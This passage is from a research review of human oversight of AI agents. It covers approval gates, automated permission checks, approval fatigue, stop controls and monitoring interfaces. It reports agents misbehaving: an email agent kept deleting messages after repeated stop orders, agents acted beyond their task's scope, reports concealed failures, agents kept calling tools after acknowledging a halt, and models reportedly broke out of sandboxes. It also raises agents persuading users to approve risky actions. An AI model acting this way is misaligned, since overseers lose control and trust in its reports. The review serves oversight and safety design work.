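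Batched review can also become habitual. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable.

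### Gates set by reversibility and reach

A gate is a rule that determines which actions go ahead and which stop for review. Two properties of an action are especially useful for setting a gate: whether anyone can undo the action, and how far its effects reach beyond the agent's workspace. The table shows one way to combine them.

| | Effects stay in the agent's workspace | Effects reach other people, shared systems or money |
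|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Go ahead and record it in the trace, as when editing a file that has a saved history | Go ahead within set limits, then include it in a batched review, as when changing a shared calendar |
| Hard to undo | Make a backup or ask, as when deleting the only copy of a dataset | Ask every time, with a preview, as when making a payment or publishing a report |

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Some products run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, and ask for approval only when it needs to reach outside. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

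Even reading can do permanent harm, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. In the invoice example, a gate would make the agent ask for approval before sending the file, but the prompt would still need to show where the contents came from, because the user's decision depends on what it shows.

### Automated checks

An automated check is a separate model or rule that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. When the agent proposes an action:

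1. Fixed rules allow anything that only reads information, along with edits to files inside the current project.
2. A model makes a quick decision about everything else, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
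5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. Human approvers often lack this protection. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Building the approval prompt from a record of the action, as Hossain and colleagues did, gives the agent less opportunity to do this than letting it write the description.

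Claude Code now starts with such a check switched on for every type of subscription, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How users respond to prompts

The largest set of figures on approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them.

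Most commands are safe, and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Other figures are better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. About half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time.

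Researchers can measure how many dangerous actions people miss only if they know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through the automated check.

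The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
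| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the person and the check allowed it, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the person would stop alone and about half a point more than the check would stop alone. Gaining that half point requires every user to keep answering every prompt.

People would contribute more if they and the check tended to miss different commands. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have refused about 13.6% of the 116 commands that got past the check, or roughly 16, but they refused only six. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise, so people were least helpful with the commands the check missed.

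It also matters who has the final say. If the check passed suspicious commands to people who could overrule it, and they judged the commands as people did in the trial, only 137 would be stopped. A prominent warning would presumably make people more careful, but passing the decision to them may not be enough. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model referred all seven excessive actions to participants in neutrally worded prompts, and the participants approved 46% of those actions.

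People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the drop, but it may also be that people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because people missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Cutting the number of prompts would help, but people would also need prompts they can judge and a reason to care about the answer.

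### How much the trial proves

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. Small choices in the analysis are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the design of the trial may have widened it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone who sees a command to delete files in a test environment may reasonably think it will do no harm. A developer whose own work is at stake has more reason to stop. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

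The trial also used only one kind of danger, commands that were clearly harmful as written, which a model trained on large amounts of code should be good at recognising. And because every command that counted was dangerous, a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It also missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far, although there were only 52 such cases and Anthropic has since changed the check.

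The comparison was with people clicking through prompts as usual, not with people who had time, good previews and responsibility for the outcome. Better-supported reviewers can do much more. People refused 76% of forbidden requests with the best of Hossain and colleagues' prompts, and 45% even with the plainest. But half of the requests in that experiment were bad, so reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. In ordinary use, an agent may make hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one, and Anthropic's trial was closer to that. Designers most need to know how well people review requests when previews are good and danger is rare, and neither experiment tested this.

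Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Using real sessions avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but users chose their own type of approval and may have chosen differently for risky work.

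Independent researchers have found that automated checks often approve actions they should block. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one, the user asks the agent to delete outdated files without saying to delete only the user's own. Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to touch, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. The checks also blocked 10% to 37% of the actions the agents were allowed to take.

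Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help, because the checks lacked information. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits of the task and had the checks judge the same actions again. Errors fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and unnecessary blocks fell to 3% or less. When the agents themselves received the sentence and restarted the tasks, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 attempts.

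These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's trial. A check can detect a command that would be dangerous in almost any project, but it can't detect that a colleague owns certain files if nobody has mentioned it. The user often knows this. A person's approval is therefore most valuable for actions whose harm depends on facts only that person has, and least valuable for commands any expert would recognise as destructive. An interface could ask the user to state the limits of the task at the start, leave routine commands to the check, and save prompts for questions about ownership, recipients and money. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

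### Why people reject more plans than commands

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, and several differences may explain the gap. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is trying to achieve, so users can compare it with what they want. They usually review one plan but a long series of commands. The plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task and a change wastes little effort. A command interrupts them later, and refusing it may stall the agent.

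Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. A user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or incomplete, and expect a better version, which is closer to consultation at level 3 than to approval. Refusing a command usually means that the user thinks it is wrong or risky, and commands may deserve rejection far less often than plans do. A strict level 4 agent shows its plan only for information, so it doesn't offer plan review, which users seem to take most seriously.

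A high rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people are good at finding dangers in plans, and most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted the flawed plans. To separate the effect of attention from that of the quality of what people review, researchers would have to put the same error in a plan for one group and in a command for another.

Even so, command prompts could borrow some features of plans. They could show which step of the plan a command belongs to and what it will change, and let the user explain a refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a user refuses to let the agent delete a folder, the agent needs to be told whether to choose a different folder or stop deleting things.

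### When a machine gives the approval

Suppose a person asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a checking model allows or blocks each of the agent's commands until the job is done. The agent needed approval for every command, which suggests level 4, but the person had no involvement after making the request, which suggests level 5.

Feng and colleagues allow the user to be an AI, so an agent can be at level 4 with no person present. The clearest case is when one agent gives the bug to a second agent and approves its commands. The checking model in the lunch example isn't the user under their definition, because it didn't make the request. The agent in that example is at level 4 only if the checking model counts as standing in for the person. There is some reason to count it that way, since Claude Code's check evaluates actions against the user's messages and against rules the user can change.

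If only people count as users, the agent is at level 5 for everything the check settles. It is at level 4 only where its design brings a person back in, as Claude Code's does after repeated blocks. When Claude Code runs as a background process with no screen, nobody is available to ask, so the software ends the process without a person ever acting as approver.

For questions about human oversight, it is more useful to count only people as users. Otherwise a developer could lower an agent's official level of autonomy just by adding a filter. A fixed list of forbidden commands also allows or blocks every action, but hardly anyone would say it makes the absent user an approver. Counting AI users is more useful for designing messages between two agents, because the approving agent needs much the same information as a person would.

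A label can avoid the ambiguity by naming the approver, for example "a model approves each action, and a person is asked after three blocks in a row". Products don't always make clear who the approver is. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for an email tool to "Needs approval", but it still created a draft without asking them, apparently because a model had inferred their consent from the request. A user who expects to approve each action beforehand has little reason to watch the agent as an observer would.

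## Level 5: monitoring an agent and stopping it

A level 5 agent never asks for approval, so its user can only learn what it is doing by monitoring it. The user is an observer who follows the agent's work without contributing to it. Feng and colleagues give the observer one control, an emergency off-switch, but don't specify how it should work or what would alert the user that it is needed.

### Seeing, pausing, stopping and undoing

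A product that offers "oversight" of an agent may give the user any of four separate powers.

| Power | What the user can do | What the software needs | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Follow what the agent is doing and has done | A record of each action, made as it happens | The user may watch a mistake without being able to prevent it |
| Pausing | Hold the agent and let it continue later | Saved progress, and a way to hold every pending action | The environment may change in the meantime |
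| Stopping | End the work for good | Control over every process still working on the task | Finished actions stay finished |
| Undoing | Put things back as they were | Backups, saved histories or a reverse action for each kind of effect | Some effects, such as a sent email, have no reverse |

Monitoring an agent, stopping it and undoing its changes are separate powers, and a user may have one without the others. A user may be able to read an agent's trace on a phone but have no way to stop it. If the agent edits a document with a saved history, the user can undo its changes even if they noticed too late to stop it.

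The record should come from the software that runs the agent's tools, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures and their stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions.

When an agent does several things at once, pausing it may not stop them all. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examines the pause, cancel and timeout functions in agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. It finds that in several independently designed frameworks, sensitive actions can take effect during a pause, although developers assume they can't. If an agent prepares two actions together, one can wait for approval while the other goes ahead. If the second action sends an email, refusing it later has no effect. The solution is a gate outside the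 agent that holds every action until the user decides.

Pausing an agent also lets the user redirect it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents running on six models by interrupting them to add to a request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions from the old request. After a redirection, the interface should therefore show the agent's new goal and which earlier results it is keeping.

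*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups all these ways of intervening under a principle it calls interruptibility. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. The paper recommends that developers put these controls outside the agent's reasoning, partly because a capable agent might resist being shut down. But an agent can also keep running because the user's order to stop was sent only as a message.

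### A typed instruction and an enforced stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an agent that people direct through chat apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Over about three minutes she asked what it was doing, then typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept issuing commands. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) reports that Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

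According to Yue, the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue working, and her instruction was lost in the process. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but it existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing else prevented the agent from deleting mail. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions whatever happened to the conversation.

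OpenClaw did have an enforced stop, which the program carries out without consulting the model. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the program had previously responded only to "/stop" or to one of six words sent alone: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. None of Yue's messages matched, so they presumably reached the model as ordinary text. If she had typed only "stop", the program would probably have ended the run.

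OpenClaw release notes from just after the incident list new stop triggers very close to the phrases Yue had used, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". A message still has to match a trigger exactly, presumably so that "stop after the first fifty emails" doesn't end the whole run. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, other messages sent during a run steer the model at its next step by default. These include "Please stop deleting my email", which is not a trigger. A person in a panic shouldn't have to remember a list of phrases, so every device that can start an agent should also have a button to stop it.

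After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a rule requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. But the rule was another written instruction, so it could fail in the same way.

The incident is well documented, but mostly from Yue's side. Ahmed's Fortune article, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), draws on her posts. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while a conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said it deleted the entire inbox. Yue said she had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive but might have missed one, so compaction may not be the whole explanation.

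An agent may also claim to have stopped when it hasn't. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating safety tests, gives an example of a failed interruption in which the agent acknowledges the pause but keeps calling tools. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) records separately whether an agent issues any more commands after a halt and whether its final message mentions the halt. An interface should likewise confirm a stop by checking which processes are still running rather than by relaying the agent's reply.

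### What can continue after a stop

Even an enforced stop ends only the processes it reaches. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out where someone can halt an agent and who controls each of those points. For example, the company that provides the model can stop it from answering, but the program that called the model keeps running, and any tool calls the program has already issued may keep running too. A complete stop may require several companies to act.

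Some actions will be half finished when a user stops an agent. For example, the agent may have submitted a payment to which the bank has not yet replied. *Panic Stop*, documentation for a small agent project called GoClaw, warns that stopping cannot recall a network request already sent. The interface should therefore list what the agent finished, what it never started and what is uncertain. The user can then check with the bank before trying the payment again, to avoid paying twice.

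Stopping an agent instantly can also do damage, for instance if it has updated only half the records in a database. The European Union's AI Act, which *The Law of Stop* quotes, refers to a stop button or similar procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state". For the database, that could mean completing the update or undoing the changes already made.

Late results are another problem. If the user stops an agent and restarts it with new instructions, work left over from the first run could overwrite work from the second. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which output can take effect only if its version of the run has permission. The system withdraws the old version's permission before cleaning up. In tests that replayed the timing of real interruptions to coding agents, no output from an obsolete version took effect.

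Many agents start subagents to do parts of the work. As OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the agent's subagents and any subagents they have started, and clears the queue of waiting messages. But one of the commands that other programs can use to abort a chat cancels subagents only if it names a particular run. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background also keep running. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to kill these, which means relying on the agent they have just stopped. If OpenClaw can't cancel every subagent, it reports an error with how many it stopped and how many it couldn't, which is much more useful than a message saying "stopped".

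Stopped work can also start again. On Cloudflare, whose platform can host agents, a forcibly stopped subagent keeps its stored data and restarts the next time another program calls it. If the main agent is still running, the stop might last only seconds. OpenClaw can resume unfinished subagents after its server restarts unless the user explicitly stopped them, so restarting the server doesn't reliably end their work.

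Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because they aren't running when the user presses stop. If an agent has arranged to email a report every morning, ending its running processes won't prevent tomorrow's email. The software has to suspend the schedule as well, and the interface should show any scheduled jobs beside the stop button. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys is a useful backup because it limits what a job can do if it still starts later.

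None of these measures reverses what the agent has already done. The Singapore Consensus gives responsibility for that to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the company that deployed it, the platform provider or both. It also recommends graduated controls, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. Isolation is useful when the user isn't sure what is wrong, because it cuts the agent off from other systems while preserving evidence of what happened.

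### Ways of monitoring

The user has to notice a problem before using any of these controls. One way to do so is through a live view of the agent's screen, which can reveal a mistake early, but only to someone who is watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to have an agent compare the price of annual passes to an aquarium with the price of daily tickets. The agent assumed the family lived outside the state, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be looking at the right moment.

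A full trace lets the user review each step, while a summary gives only a short account. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 10 gave detailed traces with visible reasoning and six showed summarised reasoning without details of the tool calls. For many business agents, the public documentation didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

An alert on exception notifies the user only when something unusual happens, such as the agent trying to open a private folder or spend above a limit. This suits level 5 better than constant watching, since the user is usually busy elsewhere. But somebody has to define the exceptions in advance. In the aquarium task, the agent sometimes couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. An ordinary alert would have missed this, because no program crashed and the agent didn't exceed any limit.

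The agent can use its final report to state the assumptions behind the result and link each claim to its evidence. Here it would state that the child's price was an estimate. This helps the user decide whether to rely on the answer, but the report comes too late to prevent any of the agent's actions.

### Long traces and short summaries

The more a trace contains, the harder it is to find the one step that matters. A summary is quicker to read but can leave that step out. "Compared annual passes with daily tickets" accurately describes the aquarium task but omits the estimated price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a better compromise in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

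In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, to order a pizza, collect recipes for tuna appetizers and compare aquarium prices, all at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve price comparisons. In the faulty pizza order, the trace showed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. In six of the price comparisons, the agent estimated the child's ticket price. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer.

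Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Some also had doubts but didn't pursue them. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three ways of condensing a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design described the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification design listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would not want guest passes. The full trace remained available beside each design. Participants used each design to judge two wrong answers and one right answer.

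| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one correctly. The specification design directs attention to the answer, but some participants found it confusing to see the requirements separately from the process, and they consulted the full trace more often.

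The ranking of the designs is only suggestive. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so each design beat the next by three judgements. Each design also had its own set of tasks, and the specification design may have had easier ones.

### The final interface

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification design with the full trace. A mark on each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or left it uncertain. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

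| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g, the measure used in the reviews of human-AI teams, can be calculated for the confidence result. Confidence after a missed error rose by 1.18 points, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary, was about 1.34 points. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives 0.88, and correcting for small samples reduces this to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

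The new interface therefore seems to have made people faster when they found an error and more confident when they missed one, with little effect on accuracy. The published averages also imply that it did not help people catch more of the agent's mistakes, since they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the standard trace.

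The 95% intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, show how little a study of this size can settle. The interval for time includes zero, so there may have been no real improvement in speed. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain. The confidence result only just excludes zero and is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. Some participants contributed more than one of these errors, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The time comparison also covers only the errors that people found, which may have differed in difficulty between the two conditions.

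Small studies are more useful for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. If three of six people miss an estimated price, the trace clearly doesn't make such estimates obvious enough. But a study of 12 employees of one company can't show how often the public would miss them. The conditions also differed from everyday use. Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, and several said they wouldn't normally make that much effort.

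The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions shown in the new interface by hand, and they followed the agent's trace even when it was wrong. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. These ticks may explain some of the false confidence. A safer design could reserve the tick for claims that a separate program has checked against the original source, and mark the rest as the agent's own claims.

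Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored and what it had searched for without success. An ordinary list of actions, however detailed, doesn't include this information. An observer who can see that the agent never found a child's ticket price, for example, has a reason to question the total.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors can accumulate over many steps with nobody to correct them. They say it might be justified when the agent works in a closed environment or when human involvement would make the results worse.

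A closed environment, or sandbox, is the stronger justification. An agent that explores a simulated world can make serious mistakes without hurting anyone outside it. But this only works if the agent can't get out, and Fortune (2026) reported incidents in which frontier models hacked their way out of secured environments. A sandbox also doesn't control what people do with the results. An agent in a sealed environment could use downloaded data to write a report on the economy, and an error in the report could still lead a reader to make a bad decision.

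There is good evidence that human involvement can make results worse. This happened in He and colleagues' experiment when users could edit a correct plan. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that it also happened, on average, when people were paired with a stronger AI. These findings support letting a capable agent work without asking for help, but not removing the pause button, because neither study tested whether letting people interrupt an agent does harm.

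Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents. In the 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing alone won't make such agents safe, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has specified and so can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Someone therefore has to assess the agent's actions while it works. This assessment is much less useful for a strict level 5 agent, because an observer who sees a small mistake can only let the agent continue or shut it down completely.

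The same paper shows why keeping a person involved may not be enough. Agents produce information faster than people can review it, and long use of automation can weaken the attention and skill that oversight requires. A level 4 agent whose user approves everything may be no safer than a level 5 agent with a good automated check. Banning level 5 would therefore do little good unless the people still involved had information and controls they could use.

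The two sides disagree less than they seem, partly because they define full autonomy differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes a well-sandboxed agent, while Feng and colleagues' definition depends on whether the user can intervene. Someone could consistently support a level 5 agent in a simulation and oppose one with access to bank accounts and email.

Outside a sandbox, even an agent that never needs help should have controls for pausing it, redirecting it and reversing its work, but someone other than the user can hold them. A customer might only be able to watch a company's agent process a refund, while the company's staff can pause the agent and correct the amount. The agent would be at level 5 for the customer and still meet the Singapore Consensus's principle of interruptibility, as long as the staff can see enough to know when to step in.

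## How much one person can supervise

Controls for pausing or correcting an agent are useful only if the supervisor notices a problem and knows how to respond. Both abilities may weaken as the agent takes over more of the work, and each additional agent further divides the supervisor's attention.

### Why automation can leave people unprepared

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens to people who operate automated industrial plants. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

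1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. People lose skills they don't practise, and they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results.
3. Someone who isn't controlling a process has no detailed picture of its current state and needs time to build one.
4. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than routine work.
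5. Automation therefore leaves people with the hardest cases while making them less prepared to handle them.

The second premise may take a generation to show its full effect. The people monitoring automated plants in Bainbridge's day were former manual operators, and she worried that their successors would never acquire the skills they relied on. Today's experienced programmers similarly learned to write software before agents could do it for them.

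She supported the third premise by noting that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer who has to step in after a coding agent has worked alone for three hours gets no such preparation unless the interface provides a briefing.

She also doubted that people could keep watch. Vigilance studies show that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can keep watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

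One part of Bainbridge's argument fits AI agents less well, because an agent's work is often easier to check than to do. Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions if the computer was there because human judgement wasn't good enough. But a shopper who can't compare forty websites in a minute can still see at once that the agent has put the wrong charger in the cart.

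The conclusion also does not settle whether automation does more harm than good. If failures are rare, better routine work can outweigh a worse response to them. Experiments are needed to measure both effects.

### Experiments on the degree of automation

The broadest test is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised and defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The degree of automation (DOA) is higher when a system does more of a given function, or when it chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information. The lumberjack effect is the prediction that more automation should help while it works and hurt more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

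For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and calculated how well this ranking correlated with the ranking of the results. A correlation of 1 means that a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
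| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence is strongest for better routine performance. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and two experiments found that more automation meant more work. The correlations measure how consistently the results pointed one way, but not how much better or worse people performed.

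People's performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when the automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In experiments that compared systems with and without this ability, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90), though the second figure comes from just two experiments. If this holds for AI agents, users should find it much harder to step in for an agent that decides what to do than for one that only prepares the evidence.

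### Results from a control room

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four tested anyone else, such as pilots or air traffic controllers. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one of the four measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no effect either.

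The two researchers had studied operators in realistic simulators for about twenty years and found that the standard models predicted little. They discussed this work in a 2018 talk called *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, describes an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The researchers varied how much of the work a computer system did for the crews. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the models predicted it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

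Wickens and colleagues gave five reasons to doubt that this was a fair test:

- The plant failed, for example when a valve didn't close, but the system that helped the crews kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings currently were.
- The operators' own ratings of how far automation put them out of touch did follow the predicted pattern.
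- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect.
- It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their conclusion. Both sides were defending positions they had held for years.

The first objection matters most for AI agents. The crews had a faulty plant but a sound support system, much like a developer whose coding agent correctly helps them find out why a website has crashed. More automation should make that job easier. The control-room experiment didn't test anything like the harder job of noticing that the agent itself has misunderstood the request. Expertise may also explain some of the difference, since licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a task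 they learned a few hours earlier. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that every professional will lose touch with an automated system, but it gives little reason to expect that they will catch the system's mistakes.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people supervising an agent on web pages that could mislead them both. The researchers built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with a different dark pattern. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data.

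Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about manipulation. Participants watched recordings of Operator at work, to avoid delays and keep the agent's behavior the same for everyone. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

Tang and colleagues report that oversight made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published percentages show an improvement in only ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by nine percentage points.

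Some of the improvement came from the agent. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table averages people's results separately for these two groups of tasks.

| Operator's behavior without a supervisor | Patterns avoided by people working alone | Patterns avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
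| Avoided the pattern (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

In the first group, a supervisor could succeed by doing nothing. The second group is a better test of oversight because the outcome depended on the supervisor. People did better in this group than they had alone, but still failed to stop the manipulation almost half the time. In one of these tasks, however, a site misleadingly suggested that users had to register, and only 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone.

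Supervisors often avoided manipulation without recognising it. Many did so by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

Some supervisors looked only at the item the agent had selected, and one said they "did not even see other ones". Eight said they missed some of the agent's actions because they kept switching between watching them and reading its written plan. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

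The participants used fictional personal details and spent none of their own money, so they had less reason to be careful than real customers. The sessions lasted only about an hour, too short to show whether supervising an agent makes people worse at it.

### Whether supervising erodes the ability to supervise

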